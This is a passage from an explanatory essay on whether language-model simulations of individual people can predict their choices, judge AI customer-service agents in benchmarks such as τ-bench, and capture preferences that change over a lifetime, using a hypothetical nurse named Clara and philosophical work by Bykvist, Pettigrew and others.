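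In each psychology experiment, the researchers compared responses under different conditions, such as whether somebody had caused harm on purpose. Simulated people reacted in much the same direction as real ones but far too strongly. Measured in standard deviations, the richest simulation's effects were typically 4.9 times as large as the participants'. In an experiment on power and trust, all 513 demographic simulations in one condition chose a particular option, compared with only 1 of 539 in the other, while the difference among real participants was modest. A little over a third of the richest simulation's exaggeration came from the narrower spread of its answers, and the rest from larger differences between the conditions. Five experiments are too few to generalise from with confidence, but a simulated Clara might likewise overreact to whatever a description of a future stresses.

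### Choices with money at stake

The five economic games come closer than the survey to what an optimiser would need, because participants made choices that affected what they earned. In the dictator game, a person divides money between herself and a stranger. In the trust game, she can send money to somebody who receives three times the amount and decides how much to return. Participants played both roles. In the public goods game, each dollar a player puts in a common pot returns only fifty cents to her but also benefits the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

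Rich information about the participants didn't improve the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with the richest information differed from participants' choices by 0.29 on average, and the demographic simulation differed by 0.27. The gap between the two was not significant. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28. When participants chose again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The fine-tuned model's error was 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

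The study reports two retest correlations for these games, 0.90 and 0.44, which measure different things. The researchers got 0.90 by correlating each person's five choices with the same person's choices two weeks later, then averaging over people. This mostly reflects that nearly everyone gives more in the same games. They got 0.44 by taking one game at a time and checking whether the people who gave more than others the first time did so again.

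| Correlation | Simulation from demographics | Simulation from interview and surveys | Participants' retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between one person's five games | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Between people, within each game | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

A simulation can do fairly well in the upper row by predicting how people in general play. The lower row measures how well it predicts the ways a particular person differs from others, which both simulations do very poorly. Unreliable choices lower these correlations, but this explains only part of the failure. The interview simulation also scored 0.11, and correcting for unreliability on both sides raises its correlation only to 0.19.

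The personality questionnaire shows the same difference between measures. The interview simulation's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with participants' scores when the researchers compared the five traits within one person, and 0.56 when they compared people on each trait. The comparison between people matters more for Clara, because we already know that most people prefer good jobs to bad ones, and we want to learn from the simulation what she in particular prefers.

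Park and colleagues attribute the poor predictions in the games to "hyper-rationality", a tendency of simulated people to behave more rationally than real ones. For each game, they worked out which choice would have earned a player the most and measured how much closer the simulations came to it than the participants did. On average, the richest simulation was closer by 0.043 and the one based on demographics by 0.042. Participants were closer by 0.013 in their second round than in their first.

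That name fits the details only loosely. Most of the excess comes from the public goods game, where the simulated players contributed 56% of their money and the real ones 74%. That difference adds 0.18 / 5 = 0.036 to the average over five games. In the trust game, people returned 47% of the tripled amount, so each dollar sent brought back about 3 × 0.47 = $1.41 and sending everything was the most profitable choice. The real participants sent 68% and the simulated players only 52%, which made them less profit-seeking than the people they copied. When the model had no information about anyone, it sent 50% and contributed 50%. The simulations seem to have stayed near this default in both games, and the default happened to look more rational than the real players' behavior in the public goods game.

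### New questions for the same people

Peng and colleagues tested simulated individuals on a wider range of tasks. They used an existing dataset, Twin-2K-500, which contains more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans, including personality tests, economic choices and reasoning tests. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing misinformation, and gave each person's simulation the same tasks. They preregistered the studies and the 164 outcomes they would compare, publishing the list before seeing the results. Most of the simulations ran on GPT-4.1.

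They calculated accuracy by dividing the distance between the person's answer and the simulation's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation between people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
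| None (the model's usual answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the simulations more than 500 of a person's answers made them no more accurate than giving them 14 demographic facts, but it did improve the correlation with people's real answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A simulation from demographics might answer 3 for both. A richer simulation might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off for each person but puts them in the right order. That helps a researcher who wants to know who feels less in control, but not an optimiser that acts on each person's score, at least until somebody finds and corrects the one-point error.

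A correlation of 0.20 is weak, and much lower than some of the figures in the revised study by Park and colleagues. Their richest simulation reached a correlation of 0.64 between people on survey questions with ordered answers, after an adjustment for the coarse answer categories. Their newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, may account for some of the difference. Peng and colleagues did not have that model, and the others they tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not beat GPT-4.1, whose best setting gave 0.23.

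The kind of question probably matters more. Park and colleagues' survey simulations predicted some of a person's attitudes from many of her other attitudes, while Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new things. When Park and colleagues' simulations predicted choices in games, the correlation was lower still, at 0.11. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer model raised their survey accuracy by about four percentage points but didn't consistently improve their predictions in the games. Clara's choice between complete futures would partly resemble the survey, because it draws on values she has often expressed. But the more unusual the futures an optimiser finds, the more her choice will resemble Peng and colleagues' questions about new things.

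Peng and colleagues also found that the simulations' answers varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a simulation given more than 500 answers about a person produced answers closer to those of the model with no information than to the person's own.

Their evidence that the simulations are too rational goes beyond the games. On questions with correct answers, the simulations tended to answer perfectly, while the participants did not. The simulations also failed to reproduce the decoy effect, so a simulated Clara might be harder to sway with a decoy than the real one.

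This resistance may not extend to famous experiments. The simulations showed no default effect, a tendency to stick with the preselected option, in a newly designed test, but a strong one in a classic test. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included the classic result. A simulation might then show a bias because psychologists have written about it, whether or not the person it copies has that bias.

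Other errors were consistently in one direction. The simulations were more trusting of others than the people they copied, accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and saw online targeting as less intrusive. Their answers correlated less with the real ones when one answer was more socially acceptable than the others, and they seemed inclined to give the acceptable one. If the simulated Clara favours teaching, it may be because teaching sounds like the admirable choice for a nurse. These errors don't cancel out when an optimiser compares many futures, because they bias every comparison in the same direction.

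### Replacing some of the people

Researchers often need only an average over many people, so simulations might save them some interviews even if individual predictions are poor. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) call a set of simulations statistically substitutable for people if it reduces the number of human answers a study needs while keeping the study's conclusions valid. This depends on the quantity being measured, so the same simulations might be substitutable for one purpose but not another.

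A simulation can match the average human answer without matching individuals. For example, randomly shuffling simulated answers among the people wouldn't change the average, but each answer would then be useless for predicting the person it was assigned to. A simulation can also rank people correctly but rate everything one point too high. Its average is then wrong, but a few human answers are enough to correct it.

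Wang and colleagues correct for bias in simulated answers using a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a health service wants to know how nurses would rate a new rota from 0 to 10. It simulates thousands of nurses and gets an average of 6.0. It also asks 100 real nurses and finds that their simulations were 0.5 too high on average, so it estimates the true average as 5.5. Even with unlimited simulated nurses and the best weighting, this method reduces the number of real nurses needed for a given precision by at most a fraction r², where r is the correlation between simulated and real answers. A correlation of 0.6 could save up to 36% of the interviews, while the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found would save at most 4%.

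Wang and colleagues applied their test to 12 behavioural studies reconstructed from Twin-2K-500. They added a study of what members of each American party believe the other party thinks of them, because knowing a person's party should help a simulation there. The simulations could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer information improved some aspects of performance but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

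Even the correction is hard to make for a single person. The health service can check the simulations against 100 nurses and apply what it learns to the others, because it wants only their average. Clara's designer can compare her simulation with Clara on some ordinary futures, and if it always rates research jobs 0.1 too high, he will notice. But the errors that matter most are in the unusual futures that an optimiser finds by searching for high scores. To correct those errors, the designer would have to ask Clara about those futures, which the simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

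## Simulated users as judges of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as changing a customer's order. Many tests of agents use a simulated user, since a fixed list of questions can't react to what the agent does. Unlike in Clara's case, researchers can check the simulation by replacing the simulated user with real people.

### A customer with a script

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, contains 115 customer service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. One language model is the agent, which can look up and change records in a database and has to follow the company's rules. Another model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent doesn't see. In one task, the customer is Yusuf Rossi, who is "detail-oriented" and wants to exchange his keyboard for one with clicky switches and his thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the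 shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, he would rather exchange only the thermostat.

When the conversation ends, a program scores it. The agent succeeds only if the database is in the one state that counts as correct and the agent's messages contain any information the instructions ask for (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, *Lost in Simulation*, 2026).

The simulated customer in τ-bench takes part in the conversation but doesn't rate it. Researchers can add a rating by giving the model a questionnaire afterwards. They have to test the model separately as a participant and as a rater, because it can do well in one role and badly in the other. Among the 31 simulators in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Claude 3 Haiku gave the ratings closest to people's but had the least human-like conversational style. GPT-5.1 reacted most like people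 when things went wrong, but most of the other models gave more human-like ratings.

The script also gives the simulated customer a set of preferences fixed in advance, which Clara may not have. In another τ-bench task, the customer has $1,131 of credit left on a card and has just placed an order for more than $1,160. The customer wants to split the payment. If that is impossible, the customer wants to cancel the most expensive item, or else switch everything to the cheapest version, or else cancel the whole order. Few real shoppers would have ranked four options before contacting the shop. The ranking lets a program check the outcome exactly, but the test then measures how well the agent carries out a fixed objective, which is a different skill from helping someone who is still working out what she wants.

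When a person's goal takes shape during the conversation, it is hard to say what a faithful simulation should do. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wanted to start a YouTube channel, rejected an agent's first idea and then settled on alternate history. The simulated user, talking to an agent in a new session, settled on hidden internet systems instead. Zhou and colleagues count this as a major departure from the user's goal. But the real user seems to have found the topic while talking to the agent, and might also have chosen differently after hearing other suggestions.

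### People in the customer's place

Seshadri and colleagues had people play the customer in 18 of the shop tasks. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most comparison groups. Each participant did four tasks, with instructions like the simulated customer's but without the names and personalities. The agent was always GPT-4o.

Four models each played the customer in all 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent was the same throughout, so if a company reports 76% for its own agent and 67% for a rival's, the gap could come entirely from using different simulated customers.

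To choose the 18 tasks, the researchers had run each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They took three tasks at each level of difficulty, from no successes to five. The agent therefore had a success rate of 50% with the simulated customer on these tasks, and it managed 45.2% with the American participants. Those figures look close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately difficult tasks, where it had succeeded in three runs out of five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The average gap regardless of direction is

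Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with the simulated customer at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For the American participants it was 15.1 percentage points.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks could be due to chance. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time in the long run has a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of failing all five runs. Sorting the tasks by those runs therefore makes the hardest ones look harder with the simulated customer than they are. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, because it should move the results towards the average of 50%, not past it. But each level contained only three tasks, so one unusual task could change the result considerably.

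The simulated customer also represented some people worse than others. The researchers compared White American participants who mostly spoke Standard American English with Black American participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from the simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
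| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| African American Vernacular English, aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. The differences between countries were not significant.

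Changing the simulator's prompt helped some groups at the expense of others. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite, it matched Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English better, but matched the other groups worse. Giving it an Indian name and home city reduced the average gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but doing the same with Kenyan names increased the gap for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

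Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than those with human customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. They blamed the customer alone for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the human ones. A developer who studied only simulated failures would pay too little attention to customers who misunderstand something or leave something out. But the researchers blamed customers for departing from the script, and a participant who forgets to insist on the backlight may not care about it because the keyboard isn't hers.

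### An easier customer and a kinder rater

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* compared 451 people in the United States with the 31 simulators across all 165 tasks. Both groups interacted with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and three people attempted each task. The table gives some of the larger differences. UserLM-8B is a small model trained specifically to imitate users.

| Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
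| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Details such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages that suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

The simulators cooperated more than people did, tended to reveal more at the start and pushed back less. When a booking turned out to be for the wrong trip, one participant twice replied "Wrong reservation". In the same task, GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and moved on to another request. The researchers counted words and phrases across whole conversations, so their figures don't show how often a simulator would let a particular mistake pass.

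These habits seem to make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with a simulator. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people. It did worse with the four models trained to imitate users or sound human than with people, which the researchers attributed to those models' trouble following the instructions. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. A prompt telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration made it more like people in some respects, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

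GPT-5.1 rated the experience of dealing with the agent more favorably than the participants did. Its average rating was 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale for whether the agent seemed human, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. But it gave slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

Simulated raters aren't always more generous. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had a simulation of each person do the same shopping. The simulations tended to rate their satisfaction more conservatively than the people did. Most simulations matched their person on whether to buy anything, but only about 2% chose the same product. An online shop has many similar products, though, and a person who shopped twice might not choose the same one either.

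The program that scores τ-bench is an imperfect standard for judging the raters. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the program had marked as failures, and they considered a third of those it had passed to be failures or only partial successes. The program can be wrong when more than one outcome would satisfy the customer. The participants can be wrong too, partly because they are only playing a customer, such as Yusuf Rossi with his thermostat, and don't have to live with the result.

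### Favouritism towards one agent

If a simulated user overrates every agent by the same amount, its ratings can still rank the agents correctly. Suppose people would rate one agent at 3.2 and another at 3.0. Adding 0.8 to both ratings leaves the first agent ahead, but adding 0.3 to only the second agent's rating reverses the order. Such uneven bias can arise without anyone intending it, because language models can favour their own text, so a simulator might overrate an agent built on the same model.

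Zhou and colleagues investigated whether existing tests of simulators would detect defects in them. They began with real sessions in which people worked with agents on products such as web apps and games. A language model wrote a profile of each user, and GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user in a new session with an agent. The researchers planted ten defects in the simulator, one at a time, and compared each defective version with an unaltered one on the same sessions. They scored both versions with sets of measures adapted from three earlier projects, SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together. A set detected a defect if at least one of its measures reliably scored the defective version lower.

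| Planted defect | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues a different goal | missed | detected | missed |
| Forgets the user's requirements | missed | missed | detected |
| Approves broken work | detected | missed | missed |
| Stops too early | missed | missed | detected |
| Writes in a different style | detected | missed | detected |
| Switches language | detected | detected | missed |
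| Helps the agent fix its errors | detected | detected | detected |
| States all requirements at the start | detected | detected | detected |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | detected | detected | detected |
| Favours one agent | missed | missed | missed |

Some of these detections were weak. SWE-Together's successful measure for forgotten requirements scored the unaltered simulator higher in only 52% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the simulator approved broken work, the unaltered version had the higher combined score in only 29% to 37% of pairs, depending on the set. A researcher who kept the simulations with the best combined scores would therefore tend to keep the ones that approve broken work.

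The simulator with planted favouritism excused one agent's errors, accepted its imperfect work and gave it warmer feedback. In any single conversation it might just seem like an easygoing user, and the bias shows only when one compares conversations with different agents. Human raters who saw a defective and an unaltered conversation side by side identified the one with favouritism 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

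Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the simulator's ranking of the agents with a ranking from another source. This comparison separated biased results from sound ones almost perfectly when all the conversations with the favoured agent were biased (0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but barely better than chance when a tenth of them were (0.55). Their full set of measures detected all ten defects, but they designed it after seeing what the others missed, so it still needs a test on defects that someone else has chosen.

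The remedy also requires knowing roughly how people rank the agents, which the simulation was supposed to reveal. Zhou and colleagues took their reference ranking from real users' reactions, as labelled by a language model. A company could collect such reactions for a few agents and use them to check a simulator before trying it on other agents. Clara's designer has no comparable ranking of her possible futures.

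Simulators can fail to tell good work from bad even when no defect has been planted. A simulated user asked two agents for a YouTube channel with a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files, and the other only wrote prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

A simulator that behaves more like real users doesn't necessarily rank agents better. Zhou and colleagues used six simulators to rank nine agents. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like real users than SimulatorArena's simulator did, but its agreement with the reference ranking corresponds to ordering about 26 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly, compared with about 30 for SimulatorArena's.

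### Claims that need a check with people

Despite these problems, simulated users are very useful to developers. They are cheap, and developers can test every agent with the same simulated customer and repeat the test after every change. A developer doesn't need 451 people to check whether an update broke the refund procedure.

Ranking agents needs more care, even if the simulator is not biased towards any of them. An agent that is good at drawing out missing information has little advantage when the simulated customer volunteers everything, so an easy customer can hide which agent is better. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends comparing agents on all the tasks with simulators, then repeating the comparison with people on a smaller set that covers every domain and includes both easier and harder tasks. If the ranking stays the same, the broad comparison is much more credible. Agreement between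 several simulators is weaker evidence, because they may all be too cooperative.

To claim that an agent succeeds with a certain percentage of customers, a company needs to test it with real people from the groups it will serve. The tests should cover every level of difficulty, since an overall average can hide large errors. To claim that customers like the agent, the company needs ratings from people who have used it, and it should report them separately from task success. A developer who wants to know why customers fail to get what they need should read failed conversations with real customers.

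Showing that an agent helps people get what they want requires a different kind of study. The participants in both τ-bench studies played customers with assigned goals, so even their answers can't show how well an agent serves someone who has her own problem and might change her mind about it partway through.

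## Which preferences count when a person changes

If Clara ranks the two careers differently at forty than she did at thirty, the reason matters. She may have learned, for example, that she would have to share the laboratory she expected to run. Her ranking has then changed even though she still wants the same things from a job. A simulation that knew about the laboratory could have given the later ranking from the start.

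Clara may also just want different things than before. A preference change is fundamental if new information about the world does not explain it, although news can still cause it. For example, news of a friend's death might leave Clara with no taste for parties, even though she has learned nothing new about parties.

### A constant rule that reverses its answer

Clara's ranking can also reverse merely because a date comes closer. Suppose the hospital offers her a bonus of $500 in ten months or $700 in twelve, and she values a future payment by a hyperbolic discounting rule:

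value now = amount / (1 + 0.25 × months to wait).

| Time until the $500 is due | Value of the $500 | Value of the $700, two months later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | $143 | $175 |
| 1 month | $400 | $400 |
| None | $500 | $467 |

She first prefers the larger bonus, then switches to the smaller one in the last month. Economists call this time inconsistency. Her rule stayed the same, and anyone who knew it could have predicted when she would switch, so this isn't a fundamental change. If she instead discounted by a fixed percentage, say 5% a month, she would never switch. Discounted to the date of the $500 bonus, the $700 bonus two months later would always be worth 700 × 0.95² ≈ $632, however far off both were.

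A simulation could therefore copy Clara's rule perfectly and still give opposite verdicts in January and October. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses a similar reversal in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021). At one o'clock he would like to spend five minutes on social media, but would rather not log on than stay for thirty. Once he logs on, he wants the thirty minutes, and when he logs off, his earlier ranking returns. He suggests that the brevity of the temptation may be why we side with the earlier preference in such cases. That reason doesn't apply when a change lasts for decades.

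### Whether tastes change at all

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that we don't need to suppose lasting changes of taste, because tastes are stable and the same for everyone, and only circumstances and skills vary. On their account, people want underlying goods, which they produce from the things they buy. A heroin user takes more heroin because his past use has made euphoria harder to produce, not because he wants euphoria more than before. Likewise, people who gave up shoulder pads after the 1980s still want the social distinction that shoulder pads once gave them.

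This would let Clara's designer keep one utility function over the underlying goods. If she prefers teaching at forty because she has become good at it, he can account for that by adding a forecast of her skills.

To test the account, we would have to name the underlying good in advance and measure it separately. If two people, or one person at two ages, had the same information, skills and circumstances and still ranked the options differently, that would count against the account. But if we may invent a new good after each change, we can explain any change, just as we could make any cycle of preferences consistent by treating the options in each question as new outcomes. Another reason for doubt is that, if preferences are states of mind that depend on the brain, heroin, pregnancy and growing up could plausibly alter them directly. Pettigrew adds that when someone prefers a life without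 children, then adopts a child and comes to prefer life as a parent, it is hard to say what he wanted all along that would explain both preferences.

In Franz Dietrich and Christian List's model, set out in *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013), preferences can change without new information. Each option has properties, and only some of these motivate a person at a given time. A fixed "weighing relation" ranks the possible sets of motivating properties. Suppose Clara's research post offers discovery and her teaching post offers closeness to her family. She ranks having both above discovery alone, discovery alone above closeness alone, and closeness alone above neither.

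| What motivates Clara | What counts for research | What counts for teaching | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and closeness | Discovery | Closeness | Research |
| Discovery only | Discovery | Nothing | Research |
| Closeness only | Nothing | Closeness | Teaching |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing | Indifferent |

Clara may know the same things about both jobs at forty as she did at thirty, but if discovery no longer motivates her, she now prefers to teach.

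The model covers only some changes in preference, because its weighing relation is fixed. If Clara finds her family stifling and counts closeness to them as a drawback, no change in what motivates her could make that closeness an attraction. For her to grow fond of them, the weighing relation would have to change, and Dietrich and List don't explain how it could. In a sense, they still rely on a fixed ranking, only at a deeper level. They also leave the designer to decide which of her motives to include in the simulation.

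### Evidence that people change

A fundamental change is hard to show in an experiment, because noise and new information can both look like one. Goossens and Knoef (2025), in *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, studied the Dutch population during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants decided 20 times how to divide €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment, while the interest rate, the delay and the chance that the later payment would arrive varied. The researchers used these decisions to estimate each person's attitudes to risk and delay, then compared the estimates with that day's change in national hospital admissions.

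When that change was 73 percentage points higher (two standard deviations), the median annual discount rate was 0.8% rather than 2.3%. People were also more averse to risk and less biased towards the present. Discount rates varied much more between people, ranging from −4.8% to 9.7% in the middle half of the sample. An earlier version of the study, *COVID-19 Crisis*, reported a fall from 4.3% to 2.6%.

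The study collected answers daily, but it didn't question the same people every day. Its 2,266 sets of answers came from 2,020 people in March 2020 and 246 of the same people again in December. The result therefore rests mostly on comparisons between different people on different days. Among those who answered in both months, the effects were not statistically significant, though the group was small enough that the study could easily have missed a real effect. Answers to simpler questions about risk and patience showed no relation to hospital admissions, and the overall estimates for March and December were almost the same. Bokern, Linde and their colleagues measured Dutch people's preferences before and during the pandemic and also found them remarkably stable.

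Even if the daily effect is real, it may not be a change of taste. Goossens and Knoef suggest that people became more patient because an uncertain future made them save as a precaution. Someone with fixed tastes would do the same after reading bad news, so Stigler and Becker could accept the result. The researchers suggest that fear made people more cautious about risk, which fits a change in preferences better. But they had no daily measure of fear, and a fear that comes and goes with the news is closer to temptation than to the lasting changes that matter for Clara's career.

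For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much they had changed over the past ten years or how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared predictions by people of one age with reports by people ten years older, so that 30-year-olds' predictions and 40-year-olds' reports covered the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group reported. This held for personality, values, and preferences such as a favourite food or hobby.

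In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, a short critique, Jarrett (2013) objected to the reliance on memory, since the older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out for personality with a separate survey that tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two tests was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means no change. In their own sample, agreement was 0.51 between people's present and remembered personalities and 0.65 between present and predicted ones. People therefore seemed to remember past change accurately but predict too little future change.

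This comparison ignores random error. The Americans took two tests on different dates, so error lowered the agreement between their scores, while Quoidbach and colleagues' participants gave both sets of answers in one sitting. If the test had a reliability of 0.8, a true agreement of 0.65 would appear as about 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52, and people's predictions would have been right. The 0.8 is an assumption, but an ordinary amount of error would be enough to explain the gap.

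Faulty memory is less of a concern in the preferences study, since people usually remember who their best friend was. But the researchers asked only whether each of five favourites would be the same or different in ten years. Someone who gives each a 30% chance of changing should answer "the same" five times, even though she expects 1.5 changes on average. To check a related worry about personality, the researchers asked people how much they would "change as a person" overall, and found the same pattern.

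Later evidence on life satisfaction suggests that people don't generally underestimate how much it will change. Busseri and Harris compared Americans' predictions with what the same people later reported. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, disputed their conclusions, arguing that they had looked at average trends instead of individuals. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* that most individuals had predicted accurately or expected too much change. Satisfaction isn't a preference, so this doesn't refute the original study, but it makes a general tendency to underestimate change less certain. It's still hard to believe that nobody's tastes change in ten years, and Clara's designer can't assume that she will foresee how hers will.

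Clara's choice of job may affect her values. Pettigrew, in the Open for Debate blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. If Clara takes the job abroad, she may later judge both careers by values she would not have acquired at home.

### Bykvist's contradiction

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), the philosopher Krister Bykvist shows how badly this can go wrong. He imagines a person with two possible lives and records how she would rate both lives while leading each one. A positive number means she favours a life, a negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is neutral.

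| | Her rating of life 1 | Her rating of life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| While leading life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| While leading life 2 | 8 | 6 |

Life 1 could be Clara's teaching post and life 2 the post abroad. If she stays, she becomes hard to please: she is indifferent to teaching and repelled by the thought of going abroad. If she goes, she comes to like most things, including her life abroad, though she thinks teaching would have been even better.

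Two principles look plausible for anyone who thinks that a person's good depends on what she wants.

- World-Bound Well-Being: a life is good for a person exactly when she would favour it while leading it.
- Dominance: if she would prefer life 1 to life 2 whichever of them she led, then life 1 is better for her.

They can't both be true.

1. While leading life 1 she is neutral towards it, so life 1 is not good for her.
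2. While leading life 2 she favours it, so life 2 is good for her.
3. A life that is not good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so life 1 is not better.
4. But she prefers life 1 while leading life 1 (0 is above −2) and while leading life 2 (8 is above 6), so by Dominance life 1 is better.

The derivation uses only the signs of the numbers and their order within each row, so it doesn't assume that we can compare the strength of her feelings across the two lives. It does require a meaningful zero, which the utilities from the lottery method lack.

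A designer could run into this contradiction without noticing. If he simulates Clara in each future and asks both simulations which life they prefer, both choose teaching. If he instead asks each one how much she likes her own life, the one abroad is content and the teacher is indifferent.

One reply is that only idealised desires count, meaning those Clara would have if she were fully informed and reasoned without mistakes. Perhaps the two Claras would then agree. Bykvist answers that what a person wants, even with all the facts, still depends on her character, and the two lives give Clara different characters. Knowing how a person would feel later settles some cases. A bachelor may want to marry only if he would still want to be married afterwards, and if he learns that he wouldn't, his desire disappears. But ideals don't depend on what a person will want later. Bykvist wants to be honest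 and healthy in the future even if he will by then have become dishonest and lazy. If we defined idealised desires as desires for whatever is objectively desirable, all of Clara's possible selves would agree, but her desires would no longer help to determine what is good for her.

Bykvist's own solution is to give up Dominance. Each possible self judges only the life she leads, and we compare those judgements. In the grid these are the numbers on the diagonal, 0 for life 1 and 6 for life 2, so life 2 is better.

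He has good reasons for choosing this principle to reject. Suppose a person would rate both lives at −20 while leading the first and both at 20 while leading the second. She never prefers either, yet she would hate one life and love the other. Dominance can also produce a cycle among three lives, even if she has a transitive ranking in each:

- leading life 1, she ranks them 3, 1, 2;
- leading life 2, she ranks them 1, 2, 3;
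- leading life 3, she ranks them 2, 3, 1.

She prefers life 1 to life 2 whichever of the two she is leading, so life 1 is better than life 2. By the same reasoning, life 2 is better than life 3, and life 3 is better than life 1.

He acknowledges that his solution is incomplete because it assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life. We can use it to compare a teacher's life with an emigrant's, but not to decide what to do if the emigrant loves her life at thirty-five and regrets it at fifty.

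### Whether to become a parent

The decision to become a parent involves both changes in preferences over time and differences in preferences between possible lives. In Pettigrew's example, he prefers his present life, with close friends and volunteer work at an evening club for disabled adults, but expects that he would come to prefer life as a parent if he adopted a child. Suppose Clara is in the same position, and that we can put her utilities at different times on one scale.

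| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Clara now | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Clara later, without a child | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Clara later, as a parent | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If her present preferences count, she should not adopt, because 0.7 is more than 0.4. This respects what she cares about today but ignores how she would feel during decades as a parent. The verdict also depends on when she asks, because if she adopted anyway and asked again later, her preferences at that point would favour parenthood.

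Bykvist proposes judging each life by the preferences the person would have while living it. On this view, we compare 0.9 for parenthood with 0.7 for childlessness, so she should adopt. But a life isn't necessarily the right choice just because she would come to prefer it. If she would rate parenthood at only 0.6 once she was a parent, she should stay childless, even though as a parent she would still prefer parenthood.

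A harder case for Bykvist comes from Derek Parfit. A young Russian socialist will one day inherit a fortune and fears that it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Bykvist's standard implies that if he becomes a contented landowner, this life is good for him, however much he despises it now. Bykvist points out that ideals don't depend on our continuing to hold them, but his standard gives no weight to the ideals a person will lose.

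Pettigrew's proposal gives something to each side. He treats a person as a group of successive selves, and the self who has to decide should use a weighted average of all their utilities. If Clara's present self has weight w, her later self has the rest, and we leave out her past selves, then

adopting = 0.4 × w + 0.9 × (1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.5 × w

not adopting = 0.7 × w + 0.7 × (1 − w) = 0.7.

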